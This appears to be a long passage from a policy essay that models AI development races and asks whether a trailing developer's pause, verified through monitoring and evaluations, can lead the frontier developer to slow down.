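If the leader deploys cautiously and the risk per full deployment is near 17 percent, the laggard does about equally well by deploying or waiting. At 15 percent, it can expect a payoff of about −0.33 if it deploys and −0.35 if it waits, so it deploys. At 18 percent, the payoff from deploying falls to about −0.36 while the payoff from waiting stays at −0.35, so it waits.

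The leader's change at about 20 percent is less obvious, because the cautious version it was using is no more dangerous than before. But if the laggard caught up, both states would now deploy cautiously, so the leader has less to fear from being caught and can wait.

Now suppose safety researchers cut the risk of a full deployment from 22 to 16 percent. Both states then deploy fully, so the total risk rises from about 4 to about 17 percent. Even if the researchers cut the risk of a full deployment to 6 percent, the total would be slightly above 6 percent, still higher than before the research.

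This is less likely at high enmity, because states that hate each other may already be deploying the most powerful version they have. Making that version safer then simply lowers the risk. With enmity at 0.6 instead of 0.3 and the other settings unchanged, the laggard holds back only when the risk per full deployment is above about 30 percent. The leader keeps deploying cautiously even when the risk is near the top of the range.

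A laggard that gives its safety research to the leader may cause risk compensation, because a modest improvement in safety could persuade a waiting leader to deploy. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back their results until they would reduce the danger substantially, or work on making weaker versions of the technology safer so that states use those instead. But the leader in their model takes chances only because it has a rival. If the laggard has really left the race, the leader can wait until it has mastered the technology, and safety research will not tempt it to deploy early.

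### How much the laggard would mind losing

The forum argument requires the laggard to prefer defeat to an AI takeover. In Stafford and colleagues' model, every state has the equivalent preference, since a disaster is always worse than losing. Yet some laggards still cut corners, because they will accept a small chance of disaster to avoid a likely defeat.

As in the earlier calculations about pausing, it matters how much the laggard would mind losing, and raising enmity never makes the race safer in this model. The model also supports the condition that the laggard must have little chance of winning, but suggests judging that chance by whether the laggard's existing technology could win the race. If it could, the laggard might still be dangerous even when far behind in knowledge.

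The model doesn't include a pause by the trailing state, since both states keep learning at the same fixed rate whatever they do. A laggard that waits may still catch up. Between 17 and 20 percent in the example, the laggard deploys nothing, but the leader still takes some risk because the laggard could catch up. This supports the leader's condition that the laggard must be unable to catch up after restarting.

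With the same numbers, a laggard can gain by leaving the race. Suppose enmity is 0.3 and the risk per full deployment is 15 percent, so both states deploy fully. The laggard has only about a 2 percent chance of winning, the total risk of disaster is about 16 percent, and the laggard's expected payoff is about −0.41. If the laggard left visibly and for good, the leader could safely wait until level 3. The laggard would then be certain to lose, but its payoff would improve to −0.30.

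With an enmity of 0.6, leaving is still better, at −0.60 compared with −0.65. The advantage disappears at an enmity of about 0.9. This is a favourable case for the pause, because the laggard has little to give up and the leader loses nothing by waiting. A real leader may be in a hurry for other reasons, such as money or a third competitor.

Trying to persuade a laggard that it has lost can also be dangerous. Stafford and colleagues did not model a race that ends when one side gives up, but they expect that competitors would work hardest and cut the most corners around the moment when the race became hopeless for one of them. A leader that pulls further ahead to discourage its rival might therefore make it desperate first. Stafford and colleagues say outside countries could in principle make some races safer by helping the laggard catch up or the leader pull further ahead, but think reducing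 enmity may be better, for instance by building institutions that help rivals trust each other.

In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Both sides can have enough reason to keep this bargain without outside enforcement. When technological leadership is very valuable, however, the bargain works only for some sizes of the gap between them.

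## How the shape of the risk decides who should stop

In the forum argument, all the danger comes from a developer crossing a finish line, so a leader with no one chasing it can wait just short of the line while safety work makes the crossing less dangerous. But powerful AI may also be dangerous for as long as people keep running it, even if nobody builds anything stronger. That ongoing risk would change what a pause achieves and could change who should pause first.

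### A danger that lasts

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, call a lasting danger of this kind state risk, because it depends on the state technology has reached. Transition risk comes from developing something new. The finish line is an extreme form of transition risk, in which only one transition matters.

State risk adds up over time. A 1 percent chance of disaster each month comes to about 11 percent over a year. A pause keeps AI from becoming more dangerous, but people remain exposed to the AI that already exists until safety work catches up with it.

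In the earlier example, AI is two units beyond what is safe and safety work covers half a unit a year. Suppose that each unit of excess adds 5 percent a year to the risk of disaster. During a pause, the excess shrinks to zero over four years, and the chance of disaster in that time is about 18 percent. If development instead continues at a full speed of one unit a year, the excess grows to four units over the same period, and the chance of disaster is about 45 percent. The pause would have reduced the risk further if it had begun before AI passed the safe limit. With a finish-line risk, a developer can wait until just before the line to pause, because pausing there is as safe as pausing far from it.

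Trammell and Aschenbrenner mostly warn against slowing down. If the danger depends only on how advanced technology is, society has to pass through every dangerous level on the way to a safer one, and moving slowly means spending longer at each. Stopping forever at a level with a constant risk makes an eventual catastrophe certain.

Whether slowing down reduces transition risk depends on how the danger per year changes with the speed of development. If developing technology twice as fast doubles the danger per year, the total danger stays the same, because it lasts half as long. If it quadruples the danger per year, the total doubles, and going slower is safer.

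They also give an example in which faster progress makes a catastrophe certain. Protective measures improve over time regardless of how fast the technology advances, so rapid progress outruns them. The case for pausing AI depends on a similar assumption, that safety work can continue while capability stands still. A later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero. This is an argument against stopping for good, but not against a pause that lasts until safety work has caught up.

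### A race without a finish line

Fudenberg and Koh model the danger as a state risk. Once the more capable firm's AI is beyond the safe limit, a disaster could happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. Safety work advances at a steady speed g, where full racing speed is one.

Until then, each firm earns a profit at every moment of

exp(αA − βB),

where A is its own capability, B is its rival's, and α is larger than β. If α is 2 and β is 1, one more unit of capability multiplies a firm's own profit by about 7.4, while one more unit for its rival cuts that profit to about 37 percent of what it was. If both firms advance by one unit, both profits grow about 2.7 times, so the firms gain from progress even when neither gets ahead.

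Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, the leader may hold back to let it, and then both advance at the speed of safety work. Which pattern is stable depends on the effective hazard, which summarises the whole pattern of risk in one number. It is the constant risk that would make racing forever from the safe limit worth as much as it is under the actual risks.

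| Effective hazard | Stable patterns |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing |

The two cutoffs are a firm's losses from holding back, either alone or together with its rival. A firm that advances at speed g gives up 1 − g of its possible progress. Each unit of that progress is worth α to the firm, so it loses (1 − g)α if it holds back alone. If its rival holds back too, the firm avoids some of the harm that the rival's progress would do, so its net loss is only (1 − g)(α − β). Between the cutoffs, the danger is great enough to justify restraint by both firms but not by one alone.

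Pacing is easier to sustain when safety work is faster, the danger is greater, or firms are more patient. In the example with α at 2 and β at 1, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. The firms in the model care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier still if firms also counted the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

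### Why the leader waits for a follower that keeps racing

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5. The effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between the cutoffs. The risk grows in proportion to the distance beyond the safe limit. The leader is at the limit, and the follower is 0.1 units behind.

If the follower will race regardless, the leader gets 0.3448 from racing and 0.3396 from slowing down until the follower draws level. These payoffs are total discounted future profit, expressed as multiples of the leader's current rate of profit. Slowing down keeps the world safe for a while, but the leader loses its lead and then the race begins again.

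The table below shows these two figures alongside other outcomes calculated from the same settings. Each firm's payoff is a multiple of its own current rate of profit.

| What the firms do | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| Leader slows, follower draws level, both then race | 0.340 | 0.428 |
| Leader slows, follower draws level, both then pace | 0.370 | 0.469 |
| Follower stops for good, leader races | 0.472 | 0.216 |
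| Follower stops for good, leader paces | 0.500 | 0.286 |

Slowing down is a good choice for the leader if the follower will hold back once it has caught up. The leader does not need to be confident of this, and should slow down if it thinks the chance is more than about one in six.

A permanent stop by the follower while it is behind would also lead this leader to pace, because the leader would then get 0.500 from pacing and only 0.472 from racing. But even then the follower would get 0.286, less than the 0.345 it would get if both kept racing. The follower does best by racing until it catches up and only then holding back.

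The follower has another reason to hurry. The longer it takes to catch up, the longer the leader has to hold back while its advantage shrinks. In this example, a leader more than about 0.29 units ahead would rather keep racing than start waiting at once. A follower that slows down therefore makes the leader less willing to start waiting. In the forum argument, by contrast, a follower that falls further behind makes it easier for the leader to pause.

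The leader's choice also depends on its position relative to the safe limit. If it is somewhat beyond the limit, it may race a little further before it waits. If it is very far beyond, it never waits, because safety work would take too long to catch up.

### What the racers are competing for

The two arguments reach different conclusions because they assume different prizes. In the forum argument, the winner takes everything, so a laggard that is certain to lose gives up nothing by stopping. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, no one ever wins, and each firm keeps earning profits as long as there is no disaster. If a follower stops, its profits shrink as the leader advances.

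The leaders also have different motives. The forum's leader wants only to finish first, so it has no reason to hurry once nobody is chasing it. Fudenberg and Koh's leader earns more with better AI whether or not it has a rival, which can keep it racing after the follower drops out.

Suppose the hazard in the example is 0.9 at any distance beyond the safe limit, instead of growing with the distance. The leader would still slow down for a follower that will hold back once it catches up, because pacing would give the leader a payoff of 0.370, compared with 0.345 for racing. But if the follower had already stopped for good, the leader would race, for a payoff of about 0.526 instead of 0.500. The leader slows down in exchange for the follower's future restraint, and a follower that has already stopped has no further restraint to offer.

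AI companies have both kinds of motive, since they sell products now and may be competing for a decisive advantage later. A laggard that has a healthy business and doesn't fear the race will end suddenly is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's follower, and should not expect to gain by stopping. The forum argument fits better when the laggard expects a decisive threshold soon and its profits until then are small compared with what is at stake afterwards. In either case the firms have to see each other's progress, and Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain.

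### How much of the hurry comes from rivals

A pause by a trailing developer can slow the leader only to the extent that the leader is hurrying because of its rivals. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan separates this motive from two others. The model covers the period from AI that automates the engineering work in AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Equally placed labs each choose a fixed share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable, and a disaster at any lab ruins them all.

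One lab wins a commercial prize, and arriving early improves a lab's chances of winning but doesn't guarantee it. If there are three labs and one is a year ahead of the other two, which are level with each other, the leader has a 55 percent chance of winning.

| Case | Computing power spent on capability | Length of period | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
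| Three labs, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A lab will accept another month of delay only if the month removes enough danger. Gan calls the amount required a hurdle, and for a racing lab it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs the hurdle is about 8.3 percent, measured as a reduction in the sum of all the monthly risks. Impatience accounts for 0.25 points of this. Another 0.5 points arise because each lab counts only its own third of the shared danger, and the remaining 7.5 come from the contest for the prize. A rule that binds all three labs has to clear only the 0.25.

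The contest's share of the problem depends on whether it is removed first or second. If it is removed first, the chance of disaster falls from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the improvement a common rule would achieve. If each lab first starts to count the full danger of its own research, the chance falls to 33 percent, and ending the contest accounts for the remaining 39 percent of the improvement. The two shares average 65 percent. When Gan assumes that full-speed development carries a 25 percent chance of disaster instead of 75, the average falls to 44 percent.

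These figures are judgments and modeling choices, not measurements. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from the AI Futures Project's judgment, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose to spend half their computing power on capability. The contest had to be strong to produce such fast racing. Gan's model also leaves out the labs' income from customers during the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that income keeps the leader advancing when it has no rival.

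The model's results are another reason to be cautious about substituting safety work for a slowdown. In the model, if every lab had to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent, the labs would race faster, and the chance of disaster would fall only to about 54 percent. An agreement that covers safety checks but not speed, such as the White House accord of September 2026, would not remove the motive to race.

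### When there are several laggards

With more than two developers, the forum argument requires everyone behind the leader to stop. Gan's model suggests why even one holdout matters. The chance of disaster is 81 percent with four racing labs, 75 percent with three and 53 percent with two. For a single lab, the formula gives the same hurdle as a common rule, which implies a chance of about 6 percent. Going from four labs to three therefore lowers the risk by 6 percentage points, from three to two by 22, and from two to one by 47. These comparisons hold the industry's total danger at any given speed constant, so they show only how the number of rivals affects the labs' behaviour.

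A single lab that slows down while two others keep racing achieves much less than a common rule for all three. If it cuts its capability research to the level set by that rule, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of computing power and the chance of disaster falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is about a quarter of the benefit of the common rule.

Most of even this benefit would be lost if the lab that paused were far behind the frontier, because its pause could reduce the risk only through its rivals' response. In Gan's model, every lab's own AI can cause the disaster, so one lab's restraint directly removes nearly a third of the danger. That alone would lower the chance of disaster to about 61 percent, and the rivals' response lowers it by only another 4 points.

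When the labs are roughly level and one slows slightly, the others slow too only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value each lab keeps whether it wins or loses, where N is the number of labs. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. With two labs, the condition always holds. With three, the prize must be more than three times what each lab keeps, with four more than eight times, and with five more than fifteen times. The more labs there are, the closer the race must be to winner-takes-all before one lab's slowdown encourages the others to slow.

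Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that a race with more firms is more dangerous. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same resources among more firms increases the share that goes to speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would affect firms "whether they're in the market or not", so they may as well take part and hope to win.

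If a laggard leaves a crowded race and the others carry on, it gives up its chance of winning and is in almost as much danger as before. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that a firm can sometimes gain by committing to slower and safer development, because its competitors should slow down in response. But the commitment has to be convincing, and the firm in their model stays in the race.

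The effect of a laggard's exit also depends on who gets its chips and researchers. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can make development safer when there are few competitors, because firms then have room for safety work as well as speed. When there are more competitors, extra resources may make development less safe. A laggard's exit might therefore help if its staff and computing power go to the leader, but if they go to another laggard, the exit only replaces one pursuer with a stronger one.

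If several laggards must stop together, each one is also less likely to stop. In the earlier example, a laggard should stop if its chance of winning was below about 7 percent, given an even chance that the leader would pause in reply. Now suppose the leader would consider pausing only if three other laggards stopped as well, and each of them independently had an 80 percent chance of stopping. All three would stop only about half the time, so the 7 percent limit would fall to just under 4 percent.

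If laggards stop one at a time, the last one still racing decides whether the leader has any pursuers left, so its stopping achieves the most. But it also has fewer competitors to beat, so its chance of winning may have risen above the limit, and it could be the most tempted to continue.

### Whether a pause stores up faster progress

Even if everyone stops, a pause might only postpone the danger and concentrate it into a shorter period. While AI development stands still, companies may go on building data centres and buying better chips. When the pause ends, they could use this computing power all at once, so that AI advances much faster than it would have without the pause. People who write about AI call this stored-up potential an overhang.

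In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) tests this objection in the case least favorable to a pause, where nobody learns anything about safety during it. Computing power doubles every six months throughout. A one-year pause at the start of the 18-month period still lowers the chance of disaster by almost 5 percentage points. The early AI is not very dangerous, so waiting a year at that stage adds little risk. The overhang of extra computing power then carries developers through the later, more dangerous levels faster, which reduces the time they are exposed to those risks.

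A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because the AI that exists during the pause is already dangerous. This complicates the forum argument, whose conditions are easiest to satisfy if the leader stops just before a decisive threshold.

An early pause can lower the chance of disaster even without safety research, but a late pause depends on that research. In Gan's scenario, a year of ordinary safety work cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. If the pause begins at about month 15, halfway up the scale of capability, then on the same settings the year of waiting adds about 0.40 to the sum of monthly risks, while the safety work removes about 0.67 from the risks that follow. The chance of disaster falls from 75 to roughly 67 percent, even before counting any benefit from faster progress later. It should fall further if the leader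 also moves its idle research computers to safety work.

Gan assumes that developing AI twice as fast creates twice as much danger per month. If danger rises more steeply than speed, as it might if developers no longer had time to test one system before building the next, a rapid catch-up could create more danger than the pause had prevented. The same relationship between speed and danger determines whether slowing down reduces Trammell and Aschenbrenner's transition risk. Nobody has measured it for AI, but developers can reduce this extra danger by returning to full speed gradually.

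The size of the overhang is also uncertain. In Gan's model, computing power keeps growing at the same rate whatever the labs do, but developers that are not training stronger models might have less reason to buy chips. A long pause could then slow the growth of the chip supply and leave a smaller overhang.

The overhang creates a further problem for a pause from behind, because it makes the leader less sure that a laggard that restarted could not catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a follower six months behind that initially gets 81 percent of its progress from ideas spreading from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower gains less from those ideas as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. But if both sides stop and go on accumulating computing power, the follower can later close the same gap faster. A follower that restarted after a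 two-year pause would need less than six months.

If the laggard keeps adding computing power during a pause, the leader could be safe from it at the start and vulnerable two years later, even though neither has trained a stronger model. If the laggard wants the leader to keep waiting, it may therefore have to stop adding computing power as well as stop using it for research.

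## What rivals know about each other's progress

A pause from behind depends on the laggard knowing, before it stops, that it cannot win, and on the leader knowing, for as long as it waits, that the laggard is still stopped. Developers keep much of their work secret, yet the forum argument assumes that each can judge its own position accurately.

A leader that fails to notice a pause cannot respond to it. In the earlier example, if there is an even chance that the leader pauses in reply, the laggard should stop if its chance of winning is below about 7 percent. If the leader also has only an even chance of noticing the pause, that threshold falls to just under 4 percent.

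### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Rivals can take more risks when they know more about each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found this in a model where several teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

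The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise there is a disaster. Winning with a working AI is worth 1, losing to a working AI is worth 1 minus enmity, and a disaster is worth 0.

The value of μ shows how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 1, the weakest possible team could match the strongest by dropping every precaution. If μ is 4, doing so closes only a quarter of the gap. The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

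| Enmity | μ | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

The race is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so a dangerous winner appears only if both teams are weak. When teams know both capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever its rival is close behind, however strong both are. As μ grows, it becomes much less likely that both teams are weak, but only somewhat less likely that they are close in capability. Public knowledge is therefore usually more dangerous than private knowledge, except when both enmity and μ are low.

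When rivals know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is the gap in capability divided by enmity, capped at 1. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the gap is 0.1. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. The laggard loses anyway, with an expected payoff of 0.1. If it visibly left the race, the leader could take every precaution, which would raise the laggard's payoff to 0.5.

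This is the simplest form of a pause from behind, and it works only because the leader sees the laggard leave the race. If the gap were 0.5 or more, the laggard's exit would change nothing, because the leader would already be taking every precaution.

### How luck changes the result

In that model the team with the highest score always wins, so a laggard that knows the scores knows that it will lose. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. A state whose score is higher by d wins with probability

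1 / (1 + exp(−md)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, the state in front has a 52 percent chance of winning if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6 and 99 percent if m is 50.

When decisiveness and enmity are high, Emery-Xu and colleagues agree with Armstrong and colleagues that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge. Their results differ when decisiveness is lower and luck matters more. In an example with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer once decisiveness (m) falls below about 6. Two states that know they are close then have less reason to cut corners, because a slightly better score gives only a slightly better chance of winning. Under private knowledge, much of the danger comes from weak states that fear they are behind, and their behaviour changes more slowly as the role of luck grows.

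Decisiveness can rise during a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons in 1939 and 1940, when physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the range had narrowed, and American officials could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take. Spending on building it rose sharply, and the share spent on safety fell.

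A trailing developer can be sure of losing only if luck can't change the outcome of the race. But learning that the gap is small also does the most harm in such a race. Before rivals reveal their progress to each other, it would therefore help to have some idea of how large the gap is.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser runs dangerous tests of its own. Each state then takes less care, because its precautions protect it from only part of the danger. A trailing state that stopped testing would remove its own share of the risk and some of the pressure on the leader.

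### How long a firm can race unseen

Fudenberg and Koh add secrecy to their pacing model with a monitoring lag, L, which is the time it takes rivals to learn of a developer's internal progress. If two firms are pacing together and one secretly returns to full speed, it builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival finds out, where g is the speed of safety work.

At low risk, pacing fails however short the lag L, because the firms would rather race even if they could see everything. At high risk, pacing can hold at any lag, because racing is too dangerous to be worth the lead. At intermediate risk, pacing holds only if L is no greater than L*, the lag at which a firm does equally well by cheating or pacing. Racing remains a stable outcome at every lag.

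Under the earlier settings, with a constant hazard of 0.9 whenever AI is beyond the safe limit, pacing is worth 0.400. Cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once, and its value rises toward 0.417 as the lag before the rival notices grows. Cheating becomes worth more than pacing at a lag, L*, of about 0.61, where one unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to advance by one unit of capability. The table shows L* for other hazards.

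| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing holds (L*) | Lead a cheat could build in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Pacing never holds | – |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 1 or more | Pacing holds at any lag | – |

Developers that disagree about the danger will therefore disagree about how closely they need to watch each other. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a hidden model earns nothing and endangers no one until its developer deploys it. If hidden models can also cause a disaster, cheating is risky even before deployment and less attractive than it appears in the table.

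A leader that has halted while a follower is stopped also needs to learn quickly if the follower restarts. In Gan's example, where the follower is six months behind, the leader would still be ahead if it learned of a restart after two months, but would lose its whole lead if it learned after 12. If both sides keep adding computing power, a follower that restarts after a longer pause catches up faster, so the leader has to find out sooner.

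### The danger of stopping before a rival notices

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider the firm that stops first. In their model, a firm that stops cannot restart, and the danger exists only while the most advanced AI is still improving.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race always ends at or before the point where a firm tied with its rival would find further progress no longer worth the risk. A firm whose rival stopped further back may stop sooner, because it gains less from extending its lead. In one of the paper's examples, a leader whose rival never left the starting point stops after about 1.9 units of progress, while two tied firms continue to about 3.5. This supports the forum's claim that a visible stop by the laggard can restrain the leader, though a leader still makes some progress even without an active rival.

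Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that news of a stop arrives after a random delay. Until it arrives, the firm that stopped falls further behind while the danger continues. If the average delay is too long, neither firm gains by stopping first, and both may race until a disaster occurs.

Whether a firm should stop first also depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to stop once it learns that the firm has, rather than never stop. The table gives the lowest likelihood at which the firm does better by stopping first than by racing forever. It uses the settings of Fudenberg and Koh's main example, in which one unit of racing time carries a 63 percent chance of disaster.

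| Average delay before the rival notices | Lowest chance that the rival is willing to stop |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7% |
| 0.5 units | 7.9% |
| 2 units | 17% |
| 4 units | 30% |
| 15 units or more | Not worthwhile even if the rival is certainly willing |

These limits are low because racing is so dangerous in the example that even a modest chance of ending it is valuable. The forum argument has no such limit, since any chance of a response is enough for a trailing developer that loses nothing by stopping. In the example, the firms start even, and the one that stops gives up profits.

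Faster monitoring can undermine an agreement to stop together. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If the average delay in detecting a stop is longer than about 2.3 units, both can stop together on an agreed date. Between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, the agreement breaks down because each firm would rather keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. Below about 0.6 units, a firm is willing to stop first. A pause by a trailing firm needs no agreed date, so faster monitoring should help it however long the delay.

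Fudenberg and Koh suspect that the result could change if the second firm's AI adds to the danger. A firm that stopped would then make the race safer for its rival, which might race for longer. They have not yet modelled this, but it gives a laggard a reason to ask whether the leader is holding back partly because it fears what the laggard might do.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five things that make restraint easier, including trust between developers and having little to lose by holding back when a rival does not. A leader with quick and reliable monitoring loses less, because it can stop holding back before the laggard has gained much ground.

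### What outsiders can check

As of late 2026, outside evaluators provide the closest look inside AI companies. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, has carried out pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Its Frontier Risk Report examined the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. The report covered February and March 2026 and came out on 19 May, about seven weeks after that period ended.

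In a later, more detailed assessment, METR's evaluators were inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on training compute, staff numbers, benchmarks and the use of AI. Evaluators with these records could probably tell whether a developer had stopped training stronger models, if it had no hidden project elsewhere.

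METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which could remove confidential information from the published findings, redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. The evaluators could still publish their main conclusions about risk. Publishing only conclusions might be enough to verify a pause, because confirming that a company is still stopped reveals few trade secrets, but rivals would have to trust the evaluators without seeing the evidence.

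The delay before rivals learn of a restart is a bigger problem. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed an early warning threshold, but they published this on 5 November, just over 16 weeks later. If a developer restarted the day after its evaluators left, rivals might not know until the next visit. Evaluators who stayed on site, with permission to raise the alarm immediately, might detect a restart within days or weeks. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators for this reason.

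Developers' own reports are a weaker check. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic accepted in the private version that the true figure might be higher. A trailing developer that read only the public version would have seen its own position as slightly better than the leader did.

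Monitoring chips and data centres is a good way to check that a paused laggard is not adding computing power, because outsiders can watch for new buildings, power lines and large purchases of chips. It does little to show that training has stopped, since the same chips can train a new model or serve customers, and a data centre may use much the same amount of electricity either way. A restart on existing chips might not be visible from outside.

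Inspectors inside the data centre, or tamper-proof records of what the chips were doing, could reveal a large training run within days of its start. They would be less likely to catch small experiments, which might still produce the new approach the leader fears. In July 2026, staff at AI companies petitioned the US government for help developing tools for a slowdown, which suggests they did not think the existing ones were good enough.

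Spies and intercepted messages can provide information about sites that inspectors are not allowed to enter. A well-placed source could report a restart within days, but a government without one might take months to notice. Intelligence is much worse at proving that a rival has stopped, because a lack of evidence could also mean that the rival is hiding its work well. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that uncertainty about Germany's progress helped drive the American atomic bomb project. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

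Spying can also undermine a pause. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spies may be able to pass on engineering knowledge, including some practical know-how that people rarely write down. It adds that money may motivate AI spies more than it motivated nuclear spies, because private companies do most AI development. A laggard's source inside the leading company might both confirm that the leader was waiting and help the laggard catch up.

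### Why the evidence has to be hard to fake

A trailing developer has reason to doubt a leader that says catching up is hopeless. The leader has just as much reason to doubt the trailing developer's claim to have stopped, because the trailing developer gains from the leader's pause whether or not the claim is true.

Suppose the laggard thinks the leader is equally likely to be far ahead or only just ahead. The laggard has no chance of winning in the first case and a 30 percent chance in the second. Its overall chance is 15 percent, which is above the 7 percent limit, so it should race. If the leader announces that it is far ahead, the laggard learns nothing, because the leader would say so in either case.

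Now suppose the leader demonstrates an ability that a developer far ahead would certainly have, but that one barely ahead would have only a 10 percent chance of having. The laggard should now be 91 percent sure that the leader is far ahead. The laggard's chance of winning falls below 3 percent, so it should stop racing.

A boast without proof can speed up a race. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev declared that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues say the Soviet Union hoped the United States would think itself far behind and give up. The US Air Force did privately believe the Soviet Union was far ahead, but the United States built missiles as fast as it could. When the United States discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

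The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, proved Soviet ability and made the United States hurry. This casts doubt on Emery-Xu and colleagues' view that the United States might have held back if the Soviet Union had backed up its claims. They think the United States hurried because the gap was small; the first American satellite followed four months later. A demonstration discourages a rival only if it shows a lead too large to close, and it may also show the rival what is possible and worth copying.

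A trailing developer that wants to prove it has stopped has to do something that would set it back if it planned to restart. It could let the leader's inspectors live on site, rent out its chips on long contracts or let its best researchers leave. These steps also make it harder for an honest developer to return to the race if the leader does not respond. The trailing developer has to keep proving that it has stopped for as long as it wants the leader to wait, whereas a leader might prove its lead with a single demonstration.

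## The dispute over pausing alone with a promise to resume

In late 2026 several writers argued about a way for a developer to stop while giving up less. In a conditional unilateral pause, a developer stops alone but says in advance that it will resume if its rivals do not follow. Most of these writers had leading companies in mind, and some of their arguments apply differently to a developer that is behind.

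### Alexander's case against stopping alone

The dispute began with "Against SURA", an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about the position "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes Alexander's definition. Under it, companies that worry about AI would have to stop regardless of what their rivals did, worried employees would have to resign even from safety jobs, and a worried country would have to restrict AI even if it expected China to carry on. Alexander complains that there is "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

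He would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen. He calls everything else Plan C. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes how Plan C would work. Companies that take alignment seriously race to build the largest lead they can over companies that don't. Just before AI becomes dangerously powerful, they agree among themselves to pause and put all their effort into making one AI safe. They release it at the last moment before the careless companies catch up.

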